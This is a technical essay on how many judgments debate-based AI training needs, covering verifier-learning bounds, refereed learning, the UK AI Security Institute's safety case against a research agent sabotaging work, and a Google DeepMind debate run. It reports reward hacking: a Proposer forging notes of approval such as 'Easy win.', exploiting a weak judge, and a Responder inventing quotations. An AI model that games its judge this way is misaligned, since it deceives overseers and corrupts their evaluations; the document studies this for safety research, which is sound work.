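Suppose the Proposer and the Responder each have M possible strategies, which makes M² pairs. Draw N questions independently at random, and let every pair debate every question once. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured win rate of any one pair is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). The probability that at least one of the M² measurements is off by that much is at most the sum of these probabilities:

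2M²·exp(−2Nε²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

N = (2 ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

If all the measurements are accurate to within ε, two strategies that form an equilibrium on the training questions are also close to an equilibrium on new ones, where neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies.

N depends on M only through ln M, but ln M is still very large for a neural network. For the network with a billion 16-bit weights considered earlier, it is about 11 billion. With ε = δ = 0.05, N is about 4.4 trillion questions. At five minutes per debate, judging one pair of debaters on all of them would take about 185 million years of full-time work.

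This is an upper bound, and it treats every setting of the weights as a separate strategy, although many settings behave almost alike. Real networks often generalise from far fewer examples. The calculation shows only that counting the possible strategies gives no useful guarantee for a network of this size, so debate training may not need trillions of questions.

The number of judged games is N × M², which is far larger still. In ordinary classification, one labelled example tests every candidate, because the trainer can compare each candidate's prediction with the label. In debate, a verdict covers only one transcript, and another pair of debaters would write a different one. This is a good reason to let a learned verifier, trained to predict human verdicts, judge most debates, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018.

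### Arguments that respond to the judge

Generalization bounds assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. That assumption may hold for the questions in debate training, but it fails for the arguments, because the debaters learn to make whatever arguments win.

Suppose the learned verifier's only error is to accept forged citations, which appear in one of every 10,000 training arguments. A Proposer that discovers this can forge a citation in every debate, and the verifier will be wrong every time. Kenton and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when their model judge agreed with the truth less often as training went on.

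*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes the same loop for a model that solves problems step by step. If the verifier rejects the fourth step, the model keeps replacing that step until the verifier accepts one. This feedback moves the arguments away from those the verifier was trained on.

Reusing training questions causes a related problem. Measuring k quantities, all chosen in advance, takes a number of samples that grows with log k. If each choice depends on earlier results, as it does when a model learns in many small updates, the number grows roughly as √k even with the best methods, according to *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026). For a million measurements to within 0.05, that is about 400,000 samples instead of 5,500, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

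### Finding the first faulty step

The self-proving models of the previous section train against an existing verifier. *On Learning Verifiers* studies how many examples it takes to learn one. An argument is a list of steps. The verifier goes through them in order, uses the question and the steps so far to decide whether the latest step is valid, and stops at the first step it rejects. The learner has a set H of candidate verifiers and assumes that one of them is always right.

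For a *simple verifier*, an expert labels a random sample of arguments by marking the first faulty step or confirming that there is none. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. A candidate that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of arguments agrees with m independent labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over all of H shows that

m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

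labelled arguments are enough to rule out every such candidate with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the candidates are 1,000 existing language models and ε = δ = 0.05, this is only 199 arguments. The count grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² because the learner can discard a candidate after a single error. If no candidate is perfect, the constants in the paper's proof give 8,478 arguments, and the guarantee weakens to an error rate within five percentage points of the best candidate's. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the count is 222 billion even if some setting of the weights is perfect.

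The guarantee covers only arguments from the same source as the training sample, so it would not apply to a Proposer that forges citations in every debate.

### Rejecting every faulty argument

A *trustable verifier* must meet a much stronger standard. On all but a fraction ε of questions, it must reject every faulty argument, including kinds nobody has seen before. This guarantee holds however the debaters change their arguments, but only if the questions come from the same source as the training questions.

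This need not take more training questions if each question has only a few correct arguments and an expert can list them all. Any other argument must depart from the listed ones at some step, so the learner can treat every possible departure as a faulty example. Suppose a question has one correct argument with ten steps, and there are 1,000 possible steps to choose from at each point. The expert writes that one argument, and the learner gets 10 × 999 = 9,990 faulty examples from it.

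A candidate that accepts any faulty argument on this question must accept at least one of those examples. The earlier proof therefore still works if m counts questions instead of arguments, and the bound is again

m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With 1,000 candidates, 199 questions are enough for a verifier that makes no errors at all on 95 percent of new questions.

The restriction to a few known arguments is severe. The verifier counts a valid argument as faulty if the expert didn't list it. If there is only one correct argument and few possible steps, the verifier can also write that argument, by trying every possible step until it accepts one. In the example this takes at most 10,000 attempts and makes the debaters unnecessary. An expert who can list every correct argument doesn't need help with the question. For debate, the guarantee would have to extend from questions experts can solve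 to questions they can't, but it assumes that both kinds of question come from the same source.

Suppose instead that each question has many correct arguments, and the learner sees one of them, chosen at random, but no faulty ones. The safe strategy is to keep every candidate verifier that accepts all the examples, and to accept a new argument only if all the remaining candidates do. Since the perfect verifier is always among them, no faulty argument gets through. But the learner may reject many correct arguments until it has eliminated the overly strict candidates.

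To accept at least a fraction 1 − η of the correct arguments on all but a fraction ε of questions, the learner needs at most

m = (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

examples. This bound grows with |H| itself, because the proof has to consider every possible *set* of remaining candidates, and there are 2^|H| of them. With 1,000 candidates, η = 0.5 and ε = δ = 0.05, it gives 27,846 examples instead of 199.

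A lower bound shows that this linear growth is unavoidable in general. The proof uses a single question whose possible arguments are divided into |H| equal groups. Each candidate rejects one group and accepts the others. One group, chosen at random, is faulty. After |H|/4 correct examples, at least three quarters of the groups remain unseen, and any of them could be faulty. A verifier that accepts half of all correct arguments must accept some from at least |H|/4 unseen groups, so it accepts a faulty argument with probability at least 1/3.

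One labelled faulty argument would identify the bad group immediately, so the lower bound applies to a verifier that trains only on good arguments. A debate log would also contain bad arguments, but whether they include one that identifies the bad group depends on what the debaters have tried.

The lower bound also doesn't apply to some classes of verifiers, because of their structure. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference and the learner doesn't know which are valid. Each subset of the rules defines a candidate verifier, so there are about a million candidates. If the learner accepts only rules it has seen in correct arguments, the number of examples it needs grows with the number of rules instead of the number of candidates. This works because, for any two candidates, the class also contains one that accepts exactly the arguments they both accept. Nobody has shown that human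 standards of argument have this structure.

### Labels for the debaters' new arguments

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that arguments come from a fixed source. The verifier faces an arbitrary sequence of arguments, and after each decision an expert reveals the first faulty step. This feedback is much more informative than in the debate model of Lechner and colleagues, where nobody reveals the right answer.

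A verifier that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If it must never accept a faulty argument, it can be forced to make |H| − 1 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct arguments. Balcan and colleagues also work out what happens between these extremes. For 1,000 candidates, their formula gives the following limits:

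| Faulty arguments the verifier may accept during learning | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 8 or more | 9 |

Allowing a single dangerous mistake therefore cuts the limit by a factor of more than 20. This tradeoff is worthwhile if an expert catches the mistake during training, but not if the verifier is already in use.

The table counts mistakes, not labels. The expert has to check every argument, because otherwise nobody would know when the verifier was wrong.

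Balcan and colleagues also prove that labels on old transcripts can be a poor substitute for labels on new ones. In their example, a model writes arguments and gets feedback on each step. Whenever the verifier rejects a correct step, the model falls back on a particular faulty step. An expert never rejects a correct step, so the faulty step never appears in transcripts made with an expert. A verifier trained on those transcripts will sometimes reject a correct step, and then it has to judge the faulty step, which it has never seen.

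The VC dimension d of the class of verifiers is a standard measure of its flexibility. After training on m expert transcripts, any verifier in this example either rejects a constant share of correct work or accepts faulty work at a rate of order d/m. If the expert instead labels what the model does in response to the *learned* verifier, the rate of accepting faulty work falls to about 1/m, and the rate of rejecting correct work is about d/m. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, the rate of accepting faulty work is about 1 percent in the first case and 0.01 percent in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms.

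For debate training, this supports collecting fresh human verdicts as the debaters change instead of relying on a log of old ones. But the theorem covers a model that responds to feedback in a fixed way, while debate training changes the debaters. The table's limits on mistakes still hold for changing debaters, as long as the expert keeps labelling.

### Two provers and one checked answer

A person who can't label thousands of arguments might let two competing systems supply the labels. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, study this for a specific task, choosing the more accurate of two models. In their motivating example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding out the true answer for one protein takes an expensive experiment. Two provers help the verifier, and at least one of them is honest. To pick a model whose error rate is at most η above the better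 one's, they proceed as follows:

1. The verifier draws about 1/η² random questions and sends them to both provers.
2. Each prover reports the right answer to every question.
3. If the reports differ, the verifier picks one question on which they differ and finds the true answer itself.
4. It adopts all the answers of the prover that was right, and uses them to score both models.

The honest prover is right wherever the reports differ, so one check is enough. The table leaves out constants.

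| Help available | True answers the verifier must find | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/η² | 10,000 |
| One prover | 1/η | 100 |
| Two competing provers, one honest | 1 | 1 |

With a single prover, the verifier has to catch false reports by random checks, as in *How to Avoid Debate*, and hide from the prover which questions it has already checked.

A developer could use the two-prover protocol to compare two versions of a trained Proposer with a single human judgment. But one of the provers must already know the right answers and report them honestly, which is what debate training is supposed to achieve. Canetti and colleagues suggest that their protocols may also work when both provers are only trying to win, but they don't prove it. The human judgment must also be reliable. If the judge is fallible, a dishonest prover can pass every time by lying only about questions that the judge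 would get wrong.

The main theorem in *Refereed Learning* covers the case where both models are very accurate. Suppose one model is wrong on one question in a million and the other on three. A random sample of 10,000 questions will probably contain no errors by either. The verifier should look only at questions where the models disagree, because the others don't affect which is better. Such questions are too rare to find by random sampling, so the provers have to find them.

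To keep the provers honest, the protocol uses repeated halving, as one version of doubly-efficient debate does. One prover states how many disagreements there are in the whole set of possible questions and in each half. The other points to a half with a false count, and they repeat the process on that half until one question is left for the verifier to check. One true answer is then enough to choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's, for any ε above zero and any small fixed probability of failure. If some errors are worse than others, the factor is 3 + ε.

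This saving requires more computation from the provers, who may have to examine every possible question. Canetti and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no general method can avoid exponential running time.

To get this saving, the verifier must also be able to choose which question to check. If it has only a random sample of questions with known answers, it needs on the order of 1/η of them, even with two provers. To prove this, Canetti and colleagues take two models that differ on a single question, which comes up with probability η. A coin toss decides which model is always right. The dishonest prover says exactly what an honest one would say if the other model were right. The conversation looks the same either way, so the verifier can only guess until that question appears in its sample. An archive of old human verdicts would have the same limitation,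 so a developer who wants the full saving must be able to ask people new questions.

### Checking a single prover

Theorists call the single-prover version *PAC verification* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). An untrusted prover offers a learned rule, and the verifier checks whether it is nearly as accurate as the best one in a given class. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, credit Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff with the formal model. The aim is to check a rule with much less data than it takes to learn one. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, achieve this for rules that label a number positive when it falls into one of k intervals. Learning such a rule to within ε takes about k/ε² labelled examples, and verifying it takes about √k/ε². For k =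 10,000 and ε = 0.1, learning takes a million examples and verifying takes 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

Verification can save more samples when learning requires many because the learner chooses measurements based on earlier results. In Ngo and Kim's certificates, the prover publishes the results of all k measurements it made while learning. The verifier can then work out the whole list of measurements before looking at its own data, so it needs only about log k samples, compared with √k for learning.

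*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies a task closer to judging debates, in which an auditor checks a model owner's claim about the model's average score. Let g be the gap between the error the auditor should tolerate and the error it must catch. The auditor still has to draw about 1/g² fresh questions, but it needs to evaluate the model's answers to only about 1/g of them. For g = 0.1, that is 10 evaluations instead of 100, ignoring constants.

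Their protocol allows the owner's and the auditor's judges to disagree, but the saving in evaluations disappears quickly as disagreement grows. If the average disagreement is at most κ, the auditor needs about g/(g − 2κ)² evaluations. With g = 0.1, this is 28 when κ is 2 percent. When κ is 4 percent, it is 250, which is more than the auditor would need without help. At 5 percent, the guarantee no longer holds.

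## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case: does training try enough strategies?

For the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a debate-trained system is safe in one particular use.

The use is narrow. An AI company runs a slightly superhuman research agent in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours at a time. The agent does a week or two of human work and returns something like a research paper, and the datacentre then goes back to its original state. The main worry is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The case that it won't has four claims:

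1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because debate training continues on the agent's actual work.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1 percent of them are bad, it takes an average of ten bad actions per run. The fourth claim therefore holds only if effective sabotage requires many more than ten. But the bad actions could be concentrated in a few runs. An agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth would have the same error rate.

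### From a plateau to an equilibrium

The first claim has three parts. There must be equilibrium strategies that the debaters have enough computing power to play, which has to be proved. Training must have converged, and the evidence would be a reward that has almost stopped rising and outputs that look reasonable. The debaters must also have reached a global equilibrium, not just a local one. At a local equilibrium, no small change in a debater's behaviour would win it more games, but a very different strategy might.

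The evidence for this last part is weak, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Fast algorithms can find the equilibrium of a game small enough to list, but debate is too large for that. A debater may also have learned something from experience that it can defend step by step only with a huge tree of claims. Buhl and colleagues suspect that if training settles in the wrong place, it will be mainly because the debaters never tried the strategies that would have won. A model might also avoid some strategies deliberately. The researchers call their focus on this problem "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for its evidence blank.

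The safety case therefore assumes an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not missing out on much reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to get one. Buhl and colleagues suggest six kinds of evidence:

- predictions from a separate model of how much reward further exploration would bring
- many sampled answers from a trusted model, to show how much reward a harder search can find
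- analysis of the network's internals, to judge whether training stopped at an equilibrium or for lack of exploration
- a search for extra training data that would change the reward unusually much
- experiments on deliberately flawed models, to see whether methods that force exploration work
- further training of the Responder against a frozen Proposer, whose reward should hardly fall

This goal is better defined than detecting bad intentions, because a developer could measure missed reward. Meeting it helps only if the judge is reliable, since a debater that explores more will also find more of the judge's mistakes. Irving's proposal for tolerating a small share of systematic errors addresses part of that problem.

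### Waiting for the first honest win

Suppose the starting model produces a winning honest argument with probability p per game. The chance that N independent games all miss it is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). To bring this down to 5 percent takes

N = ln(20) / p

games, or about 30,000 for p = 1/10,000. An argument has this p if it takes four moves in a row and the model picks each of them a tenth of the time. A fifth such move raises the count to 300,000.

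Before the first win, the reward determines what the debater can learn from the verdicts. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a debater trained with a basic policy gradient learns nothing from lost games, just as self-proving models learn nothing from rejected attempts. If the reward for a loss is −1, each loss makes the losing argument less likely, but doesn't show which of the countless alternatives would win. After 30,000 straight losses, a trainer can be fairly confident that p is below 1/10,000, but still can't tell whether a winning argument exists.

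A model that sometimes wins by other means is harder to correct. If it starts with a misleading argument that wins one game in 20, that argument wins about 1,500 of 30,000 games even if training doesn't make it more common. But each win makes it more common, which can push p below 1/10,000 before the honest argument has appeared once.

Missing a rebuttal is worse than missing an opening, because a false answer keeps winning, and the verdicts keep reinforcing it, until the Responder finds the reply that exposes it. In the safety case, the same model plays both sides, so a reply that one player rarely produces is probably rare for the other too.

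An average win rate can hide questions on which the model almost never wins honestly. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *response coverage*, the average of 1/p over all questions, where p is the chance of producing a best response. Suppose p is 1/100 on half the questions and 1/1,000,000 on the other half. The model then wins honestly in about one game in 200, but it needs an average of 500,050 games on a question to get its first honest win.

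The same arithmetic gives the number of verdicts needed for the sampling test in the list above. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent sure that training missed a winning argument on fewer than 5 percent of questions, counting only arguments that the trusted model produces at least once in 10,000 attempts. The developer would need 30,000 attempts on each of 62 questions, and so about 1.9 million verdicts. Most of these would not take human time, because the safety case uses a model that imitates human judges.

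### What a log of games leaves out

A developer might prefer to learn from games that people have already judged. With only one learner, those games only need to cover the best strategy, because the learner can treat options with little data as bad and choose among the rest. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved that with two players, covering both players' best strategies is not enough.

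Their counterexample translates directly into a debate about whether a medicine works. The Proposer can answer yes and cite a trial, or answer no and cite a reanalysis of it. The Responder can ask for the raw data or question the sample size. The table gives the Proposer's chance of winning in two possible games, which differ in how the judge reacts to one exchange.

| Proposer's opening | Responder asks for raw data | Responder questions sample size |
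|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing the trial | 25% | 50% |
| No, citing the reanalysis | **0% in game 1, 100% in game 2** | 75% |

The log contains no games from the cell in bold, but any number from the other three. In game 1, the raw data discredit the reanalysis. In equilibrium, the Proposer answers yes and the Responder asks for the data. In game 2, the data confirm the reanalysis, so the Proposer answers no and the Responder questions the sample size. The log covers both equilibria, but the trainer can't use it to determine which answer the Proposer should learn to give. Whatever strategies the trainer picks, in one of the two games the players could together gain at least 25 percentage points by switching. The problem remains even if the Responder hears the opening before choosing its reply.

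From either equilibrium, one player could reach the missing cell by changing strategy alone. In game 1, the Proposer would switch to "no", and in game 2, the Responder would switch to the raw data. Pessimism about the missing cell doesn't help, because an assumption that is pessimistic for one player is optimistic for the other.

Cui and Du show that a log is sufficient if it covers every pair of strategies in which at least one player sticks to the equilibrium, and that no weaker condition is enough in general. They call this condition *unilateral concentration*. If there are 1,000 possible Proposers and 1,000 possible Responders, and the equilibrium uses one of each, the log needs only the 1,999 pairs, out of a million, that include the equilibrium Proposer or the equilibrium Responder. But nobody knows in advance which Proposer and Responder those are. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement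 Learning* (2024) extends the negative result to logs that record only which of two outcomes people preferred.

The number of logged games needed grows as C/ε², where the coverage constant C is the largest factor by which a one-sided deviation can make any move more common than it is in the log. If the log spreads its games evenly over the 1,999 pairs, C is 1,999, and reaching ε = 0.1 takes about 200,000 games, ignoring other factors.

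Training can need far fewer games than the worst-case bound. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives an example in which every deviation from equilibrium is a clear mistake, so a few verdicts are enough to rule each one out. If each deviation appears in one of every 10,000 logged games and the equilibrium pair appears in half, about 10,000 games are enough for ε = 0.1, compared with a million under the general bound (ignoring constants and logarithms). The log still has to contain some games of each kind.

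The frozen-Proposer test in the safety case checks only whether the Responder could find better replies. To check whether the Proposer could also improve, a developer would have to freeze the Responder and train the Proposer. Neither test would find a strategy that the player being trained almost never samples.

### The pull of the starting model

Training on human preferences usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which averages, over the trained model's outputs, the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each one. The trainer divides this penalty by a number η, so a larger η lets the model move further from the starting model.

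Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study two-player zero-sum games with this penalty and payoffs between −1 and 1. Their algorithm fits a model of the payoffs to n logged games and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game. In the penalised game, the players can then gain at most about

(η + η³) · C · ln|G| / n

by switching strategies. G is the set of candidate payoff models, one of which must be right. C again measures coverage of one-sided deviations, but takes account of what the candidates have in common. A pair of arguments can be missing from the log if the logged games already settle how the judge would rule on it. If every candidate treats paraphrases alike, for instance, one wording covers the rest.

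The error now shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. With C = 10,000 and a target error of 0.01, the number of games needed falls from 100 million to one million, ignoring the other factors. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rate for games with several turns.

This speed trades off against learning new arguments. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither their self-play algorithm nor the equilibrium it approaches ever makes an option more than e^(2η) times as likely as it was at the start. For η = 1 that limit is 7.4 times, so an honest argument with a starting probability of 1/10,000 stays below one in 1,000 even if it always wins and everything else always loses. The debater would hardly ever make the honest argument, even if training found the penalised equilibrium exactly. For the debater to make it in half of all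 games, η must be at least 4.3, which raises the factor η + η³, and with it the number of logged games, about 40-fold.

If the starting model produced the log, C also depends on that model. According to *REBEL* (2024), the coverage constant in preference games lies between the largest ratio of new to logged probabilities and the square of that ratio. The square matters when both sides must make rare moves. If an argument and its rebuttal each appear once in 10,000 games, they appear together once in 100 million.

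*Local* coverage is a weaker condition. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) requires coverage only for models within a set KL distance of the starting model. But a small distance still allows large changes in the probability of rare arguments. Raising an argument's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred multiplies it by 10,000 but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.08.

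### Fresh games and a moving reference

Collecting new verdicts during training greatly reduces the number needed once the model has made some initial progress. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for a single model that learns from pairwise preferences. If all the pairs come from the starting model, the number of comparisons needed grows as C/ε². If the model produces new pairs after each update, the number grows as C·ln(1/ε), because each update makes the next batch more informative. For C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 million comparisons against 46,000, ignoring constants. Both numbers are still proportional to C.

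Coverage can also get worse during training. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet basic policy-gradient training takes exponentially many steps to get close to the best reward. The reward rises throughout, but at first the probability of the best response collapses as training shifts probability to other good responses. The reward then stays almost flat for a very long time. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this, since it has to be weak enough to let the model improve. So the plateau that Buhl and colleagues would accept as a sign of convergence can appear long before training finds the best strategy.

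Huang and colleagues' remedy is to reset the reference regularly, so that the penalty pulls towards the most recent model instead of the original one. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and η = 1, each round can multiply the odds of the winning argument by e. Ten such rounds raise its probability from 1/10,000 to 69 percent, although no single round moves the model far. With enough data per round, the probability of a best response stays above half its starting value on most questions.

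That guarantee covers one learner with a fixed reward and a simplified kind of model. In debate, an argument that wins in one round may lose in the next because the Responder has improved, and nobody has proved that resets preserve coverage for two debaters who learn together. The method also strengthens only what the model already produces. If the honest argument comes up once in a billion games, the model still needs about three billion games to produce it at least once with 95 percent probability.

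Kim and colleagues can remove the dependence on C by choosing in advance which responses to compare, instead of waiting for the model to produce them. To do the same for debate, someone would have to know which arguments are worth comparing before the debaters have found them.

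## Google DeepMind's 2026 training run: debate with a weaker judge model

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results of training a large language model by debate. They used competition mathematics problems whose answers they knew but kept out of debate training, so they could measure whether the debater that won more often was also right more often.

### The game and the comparisons

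One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both sides, with a different prompt for each role. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that never changes during training. The judge can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The debating model starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it. A game runs as follows:

1. The Proposer, whom the paper calls Alice, reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
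2. The Responder, called Bob, reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The Proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the Responder gets the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the Proposer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

The word limit for critiques is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A longer critique loses reward in proportion to the excess.

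In earlier training experiments, such as Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the trainers assigned each debater an answer to defend. In DeepMind's run, the Proposer chooses its own answer. After training, a developer would keep only the Proposer's first response. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the Responder may lie, as long as its attacks improve the Proposer's solutions.

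Google DeepMind compares debate with two kinds of single-player training. In the baseline, the same judge rewards the Proposer without hearing a critique. In the other, a program sets the reward by comparing the final answer with the true one. The results of this second kind show roughly how well the model could do with a perfect reward.

### More verdicts can make a model worse

In the baseline, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The Proposer had learned to exploit the judge's errors. It wrote in a confident, authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and declared problems flawed. It also added comments to its solutions implying that the judge or the Responder had already approved the solution. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments after 30 percent of training, and almost all did after 60 percent. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000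 words to 500.

In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive during the day, and the secretary types the eighth before lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The Proposer assumed that the ninth letter always arrives after lunch and is typed first, which gives 128 orders. It then made up notes of approval from the judge and the Responder, including "Easy win." The judge accepted the answer. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed the ninth letter before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

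To track such failures, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the true answers:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The invented numbers below show how the coefficient can fall while the reward rises. In both rows, the Proposer gives 740 right answers and 260 wrong ones.

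| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exploitation | 700 | 60 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| After exploitation | 730 | 200 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily. With debate, it stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. This stability is the study's most useful result, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

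Most of the bounds in earlier sections assume a fixed judge whose errors are limited, so more judged games bring the debaters closer to their target. In the model of Lechner and colleagues, for example, the number of wrong verdicts has a fixed limit. These bounds leave out what happened in the baseline, where training itself made wrong verdicts more common and judgments after the peak did more harm than good.

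### The two-point gain

Debate also reached a slightly higher peak on the validation questions, which the model had not trained on.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate therefore recovers about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers:

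(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

This percentage is uncertain because the gap is small and its upper end comes from a single run. If that run's peak were at its lower limit, the percentage would be about 66.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats all answers as independent, although several may be to the same question. If each question appeared four times and its four answers were always all right or all wrong, the probability would be about 93 percent.

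Checkpoint selection may also have favored debate. The researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its validation accuracy, then reported the accuracy from the same data. The confidence limits imply about 3,200 sampled answers per peak in the baseline runs and about 1,650 in the debate runs, so the debate measurements are noisier. With independent samples, the best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 1.2 points above its true accuracy in the baseline and 1.6 points above it in debate. Debate also stays near its peak for longer, so it has more chances of a lucky measurement. Some of its two-point lead could therefore be luck, though this wouldn't explain why only the baseline's accuracy later fell.

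### A weaker judge and an extra round

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on the debaters.

With the weaker judge, the baseline exploited the judge much sooner. Debate was more robust, especially when the Proposer could reply to the critique. With this rebuttal, accuracy on validation questions nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal did not help, probably because that judge was already reliable enough.

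An extra round adds no judgments, since the judge still votes eight times, on a longer transcript. But the Proposer's first answer gets less training from each batch. For each question, the trainer picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it and plays each version to the end. Only the chosen turn updates the model, so going from two turns to three cuts the share of questions that train the first answer from half to a third.

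The arguments did not become more honest. With the weaker judge, the Responder invented quotations from the solution and made false accusations in capital letters, and the Proposer answered in the same style. The judge still became more accurate with the extra turn, so its accuracy didn't depend on both debaters arguing honestly.

### The missing total

The paper and its appendices give neither the batch size nor the number of questions, training steps or judge calls. They measure training only in percentages of a run. With S steps and B games per step, the number of judgment queries is

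8 × S × B

A hypothetical run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 games each would involve eight million judgments. At five minutes per judgment, one person would need more than 300 years of full-time work to make them.

Debate needs more steps than the baseline to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trains the Proposer's solutions. If progress were proportional to the learning rate and to the share of the batch that trains solutions, debate would need eight times as many steps, and eight times as many judgments if the batches were equally large. This is a rough estimate, since they don't report how much longer debate took.

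Eight votes per game are practical with a model judge because each vote takes little compute. They reduce random variation in the reward, but don't correct errors that the judge makes every time. With human judges, spreading the votes over more games would usually be better. Eight games with one vote each measure the average win rate at least as precisely as one game with eight votes, because games also differ from one another.

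Kenton and colleagues expect future systems to train on verdicts from the previous generation of models, while people write the rules of debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. They don't expect people to judge individual games, because a single attempt at a long task can produce millions of tokens, far too many for a person to check quickly. The number of human judgments would then depend on how many audits it takes to trust the model judge, which the study doesn't investigate.

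### Testing for convergence with cross-play

A steady win rate doesn't show that debaters have stopped learning, because both may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore used *cross-play*, in which a player from one stage of training meets an opponent from another. In a run with a 100-word limit, they matched each saved Proposer with Responders from the same point in training, from 5 percent of the run earlier, and from 5 percent later.

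Later Proposers won more often against a fixed Responder during roughly the first 40 percent of training, while later Responders improved against a fixed Proposer only during the first 25 percent or so. After those points, neither side showed consistent progress. Accuracy on validation questions also levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

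This is some evidence against the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared in 2018, where debaters forget how to expose lies and then start lying again. In a slow cycle, each new Proposer would keep beating slightly older Responders, so the win rates would still show progress. A cycle shorter than the interval between saved models could also go undetected.

The test compares only strategies that training has already produced. A very different strategy might still beat them, so the test can't establish an equilibrium. The test suggested in the UK AI Security Institute's safety case would be harder to pass, because it involves training the Responder further against a frozen Proposer.

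Cross-play requires additional judgments. With 20 saved models there are 58 pairings, and measuring each win rate to within two percentage points takes 4,612 games by the formula in the first section. The total is about 267,000 games, which is feasible with a model judge but very expensive with human judges.

The theory of self-play usually assumes two separate learners. In this study they share one set of weights, so an update that improves the Proposer can also make the Responder better or worse. Separate models would avoid this but take twice as much memory.

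### Tricks that work on every question

The *train–validation reward gap* is the difference between a model's reward on questions it trained on and its reward on new ones. This gap was large for the model trained on true answers and much smaller with the model judge, both in the baseline and in debate.

A small gap shows that the model learned something general from few questions, but that general skill may be persuasion. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a fake note of approval works equally well in algebra and geometry.

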